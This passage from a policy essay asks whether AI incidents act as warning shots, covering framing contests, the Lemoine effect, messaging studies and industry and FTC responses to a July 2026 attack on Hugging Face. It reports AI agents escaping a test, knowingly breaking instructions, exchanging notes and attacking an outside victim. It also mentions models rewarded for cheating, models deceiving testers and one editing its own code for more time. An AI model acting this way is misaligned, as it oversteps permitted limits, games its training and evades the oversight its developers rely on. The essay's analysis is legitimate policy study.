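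Even a new law is weak evidence that anyone has learned from a disaster, because it may only give more money to the same institutions. In a paper for a 2018 workshop, Birkland wrote that it is appealing to think disasters make problems less ambiguous and so speed up policies to address them, but that this idea needs careful examination. The flash crash of 2010 supports his caution, because it made the problem much more noticeable, but people argued for years about what caused the crash.

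### Framing contests

After a disaster, officials and their critics try to avoid blame, gain support and defend the policies they favour. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) uses the term "framing contest" for the resulting struggle over what happened and who was responsible, and describes three positions a party can take. The paper is mainly about governments and their critics, so it fits the examples from July 2026 only roughly.

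| How a party treats the crisis | What it wants | A similar position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As a minor incident | No political response | Hindustan Times reduced the attack to "automated vulnerability scans" |
| As a threat to arrangements worth keeping | To defend and strengthen them | OpenAI promised tighter containment and urged others to defend themselves with AI |
| As an opening for change | To expose what failed and replace it | Helen Toner wrote that the attack had exposed a blind spot in AI policy |

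Parties that agree a crisis is serious can still disagree about its cause. Officeholders tend to blame something outside their control, while critics blame the officeholders' decisions. A government that blames the wrong group can lose support. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 190 people. Spain's government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence pointed to Islamist militants. It lost an election three days after the bombing, though voters may have been punishing it as much for joining the Iraq war as for blaming ETA.

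Boin and colleagues drew on 15 cases and claim only to have found factors that may explain which side wins. The cases were all major emergencies, so they offer little evidence about events that one side successfully dismissed as minor. An AI incident in which nobody dies could easily be dismissed in this way.

### Would people recognise a warning shot?

People who expect a warning shot to bring action think a visible harm will persuade the public and politicians in a way that arguments about future AI have not. The Exxon Valdez spill supports this view, because the danger was well known but Congress acted only after the damage was visible. Some people in AI safety care less about politics and value accidents for what engineers can learn from them. Aviation became very safe partly because investigators examined each crash in detail. Some failures also may not appear until people use a system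 in the real world.

Others expect early harms to cause confusion. Suppose the AI system that overdosed forty patients in the hypothetical hospital had been running the pumps in twenty hospitals. One hospital might report a power failure and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspected murder. By the time investigators connected the cases, many people would have settled on an explanation and stopped following the news. People who already knew that such a system might pursue a badly chosen goal would be more likely to connect the cases early. On this view, explaining AI risks has to come before the harm.

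People can also interpret a near miss as evidence either that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew landed the 737 MAX safely, which supported both interpretations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise against waiting for a warning. They argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like present methods. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to react. A visible disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker AI, and companies could use the disaster as a reason to build stronger ones. For example, if a terrorist made a virus with an AI's help, a company might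 say that the world needed a better AI to defend against pandemics.

Something like this happened on a small scale in July 2026. After OpenAI's own models carried out an attack, the company's remedies included using AI more widely to find security weaknesses. That advice may still have been right, since attackers can use AI to look for the same weaknesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares give historical examples with different outcomes. COVID-19 made the whole world think about pandemics, and some scientists suspected that it had escaped from a laboratory. Yet they write that by August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous was continuing with few restrictions, although the American government seemed inclined to stop paying for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted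 to and the attacks gave them a reason. They suggest that politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban work on superintelligence.

Such a ban could pass without an accurate explanation of the disaster, but it might not last. If investigators later found that a badly configured router had caused the harm, opponents would have a strong argument for repealing the ban, even if other reasons for keeping it remained.

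Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that engineers could learn from an AI disaster as NASA learned from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. When an AI misbehaves, its makers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. The investigations of August 2026 did better than this suggests, connecting the attack on Hugging Face to impossible tasks, to agents that could exchange messages, and to training that had rewarded some models for cheating. But the investigators worked from what the agents wrote and did. Nobody explained the attack through the model's internal workings, which would be closer to how NASA explained the fire.

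### The Lemoine effect

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. Yudkowsky and Soares named a pattern after him in *The Lemoine Effect*, also on the website If Anyone Builds It, and they say that all alarms about AI follow it. The most easily alarmed person raises an alarm while the technology is still weak, and other people correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology improves and the danger becomes real, those people have learned to regard the alarm as foolish.

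Yudkowsky and Soares cite several events that people once expected to cause alarm, and that they think caused almost none. In 2023, Bing's chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses. Later models deceived the researchers testing them, and a program called the AI Scientist tried to change its own code to give itself more time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these systems were not dangerous and may only have been acting out a role. They predicted on their website that "when the AIs try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news."

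That prediction failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. News organisations around the world reported the escape for weeks, even after years of stories about models that had tried to escape in laboratories. It probably drew more attention because the agents succeeded and had a victim outside the company. Habituation to harmless incidents therefore does not always stop people from noticing a more serious one.

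A weaker version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim fits some of what happened. When John Thickstun dismissed OpenAI's announcement of the attack as publicity, he pointed to the company's alarm over GPT-2 in 2019. Using an early alarm as a reason to distrust a later one is close to what they describe, though his complaint was about the company's motives. In May, OpenAI staff also saw agents leaving one another notes and let the tests continue. That looks like people growing used to odd behaviour, but nobody had discredited an alarm by raising it too early.

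Research on focusing events gives some reason to think that repeated incidents make new policy more likely instead of causing habituation. DeLeo and colleagues cite findings that a single disaster seldom creates an opportunity for new policy, which comes as people accumulate experience of the problem. Those findings come from disasters such as floods, which destroy homes each time, so a series of AI incidents that hurt nobody could have a different effect. If people are becoming habituated, each incident should get less coverage than an equally serious earlier one, whereas accumulating experience should lead officials to refer to earlier incidents when they propose new policies.

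### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies think warnings about extinction are themselves harmful. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues argued this in March 2023 in response to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They said that talk of hypothetical future minds hid harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They also said it made AI seem to act on its own, and that regulators should focus on the people who build it.

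In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide. It doesn't settle whether legislators are distracted, because a committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence has less time to consider how chatbots affect teenagers.

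Other critics, like Thickstun, say that such warnings help the companies attract investment. Strict rules can also keep out smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and antitrust law, expressed a related suspicion in September 2026. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit AI development.

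The exemption would certainly be convenient for the companies, but it may also be necessary, since competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking the law even if their reason is safety. The companies' interest in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share that interest, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### Which warnings move the public

Campaigners who fear that AI will cause human extinction may do better to talk about other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling.

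Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which also varied least in how well they did. Messages about existential risk came last. The paper says that this theme performed worst across all demographics, but in its own results the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The low score for mental health depended heavily on a single message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real.

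This method forces people to choose, which keeps participants from rating everything as important, as many otherwise do. But the scores are only relative, so they don't measure how many people each message would persuade. Participants also chose messages on a screen and did not have to sign or attend anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

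Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the 18 messages they tested are a tiny share of those a campaign could use, and that they have no direct evidence for their psychological explanations, such as that people avoid reminders of death. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and their paper is a preprint. The ranking may still be right, but another team should repeat the test with its own messages.

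Their other evidence suggests why a particular victim may matter more than a general warning. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in late August 2025 when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots, including Adam Raine's. Search counts are volatile and don't measure what people want from regulators. Still, the rise followed reports of a death that readers could picture, much as the theory of focusing events would predict.

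Trippenbach and colleagues respond to the dispute over distraction by arguing that rules prompted by one harm can protect against others. Lawmakers worried about teenagers and chatbots might require independent audits or safety tests before release, which could also catch a model that tends to break out of its sandbox. But they might equally settle for an age limit, which would not prevent sandbox escapes. According to the paper, campaigners would have to argue for the broader rules deliberately.

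All of this predates the attack on Hugging Face. In earlier polls, about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. In June 2025, roughly 10,000 people surveyed in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. To measure how the events of July 2026 changed opinion, a pollster would have to ask a similar sample one of these questions again in the same words. Repeating the message test would be less useful, because extinction could still come last even if the attack made people more worried about both jobs and extinction.

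### What companies and the White House did

By early October 2026, OpenAI had paused some of its training, technology leaders had signed an accord at the White House, and the FTC had confirmed an inquiry into the industry. These steps differ in how closely they are connected with the attack on Hugging Face and in whether anyone can enforce them.

| Response | Who can enforce it | How its authors framed the problem | Connection with the July attack |
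|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Only OpenAI | Safeguards had not kept up with the models | Close: they followed the attack and later incidents |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nobody, in law | Companies needed better internal controls | Unclear: it came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission |
| FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September | The FTC can demand answers, but an inquiry sets no safety rules | Dangers to consumers | It began before the admission |

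OpenAI's pauses in training are the best evidence that the incidents changed anyone's behavior. In August the company paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September the company paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that OpenAI also delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns.

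News reports disagreed about which incident had caused the September pause. AP linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September. Neither incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman still considered the most serious example of unexpected behaviour the company had seen. OpenAI said its models had read only public information on the government websites. A company that stops training after an incident like that is probably reacting to several incidents together, which fits the idea that experience accumulates.

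These pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but the company chose when to begin them and will judge for itself when its safeguards are good enough. A competitor can keep training in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this as one reason for acting together when he called on the industry in September to slow down until safety measures could catch up.

Amodei and Bill Gates both warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Amodei warned of large numbers of AI agents working together across the internet, and the July attack was an early example of agents working together. Gates, in an interview that Keith quotes, was more worried about "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". Someone who agrees with Gates would mainly want to control who can use the best models, but that would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

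Technology leaders signed the accord on 29 September. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, describes it as self-regulatory. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An external auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's staff had seen warnings since May. The accord therefore addresses a real weakness, but a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

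In the framing contest over recent events, the accord treats them as a threat that the existing industry can manage with better controls. Politicians who saw the events as an opening for change would want a regulator with the power to stop a test. It is too early to say that these politicians have lost. If Congress took as long to act on AI as it did on oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez spill, it would pass a law in December 2027.

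### The FTC and the agents as actors

A senior official confirmed the FTC's inquiry the day after the accord, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Although the inquiry came after a summer of incidents, NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that Ferguson had begun it before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack therefore cannot have started the inquiry, though it may have widened it or sped it up. The FTC also expected to examine METR, which had helped to investigate the attack. By 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation of the law.

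Ferguson had given little public sign that he was planning this. The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur* quotes him as saying that the agency would "address problems as they arise". In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator" (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Four weeks after OpenAI's admission, he still described the FTC's work on AI as action against companies whose products fall short of their marketing (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*).

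The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* reports that on 25 September, when discussing the word "rogue", FTC chairman Ferguson refused to describe agents as actors that "break loose" with "wills and desires of their own". He said that when a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, summarised this as holding human operators accountable. In Stone's terms, Ferguson replaced an intentional cause with a mechanical one.

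This keeps attention on the companies, as Gebru and Bender wanted, but Ferguson supported it with a doubtful claim. He said reviews of the records had shown the systems carrying out instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, had knowingly broken their instructions. If a developer is liable only for what it told an agent to do, OpenAI could cite those instructions in its defence.

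Ferguson does not need the claim to reach his conclusion. The owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for the harm it does, even though the animal was not following orders. A developer could similarly be responsible for releasing or testing an agent without adequate control over it, whether or not the agent has anything like a will. The phrase "human operators" is also risky because, like "human error", it can direct attention to the on-call staff and away from whoever restarted the tests.

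As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson objected when the agency penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought it wrong to punish a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan contrasts this with Ferguson's position two years later. The two positions are compatible, since Rytr's customers would have been the ones deceiving people, while OpenAI was running its agents itself. They would be harder to reconcile if a customer's agent caused harm that neither the customer nor the developer had asked for.

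Zweifel-Keegan thinks that consumer protection law covers what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking law may cover less. The main federal hacking statute applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers. Ferguson suggested that the FTC could instead use its power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches. That would punish a developer for hiding a break-in by its agents, but it would not require the developer to prevent one.
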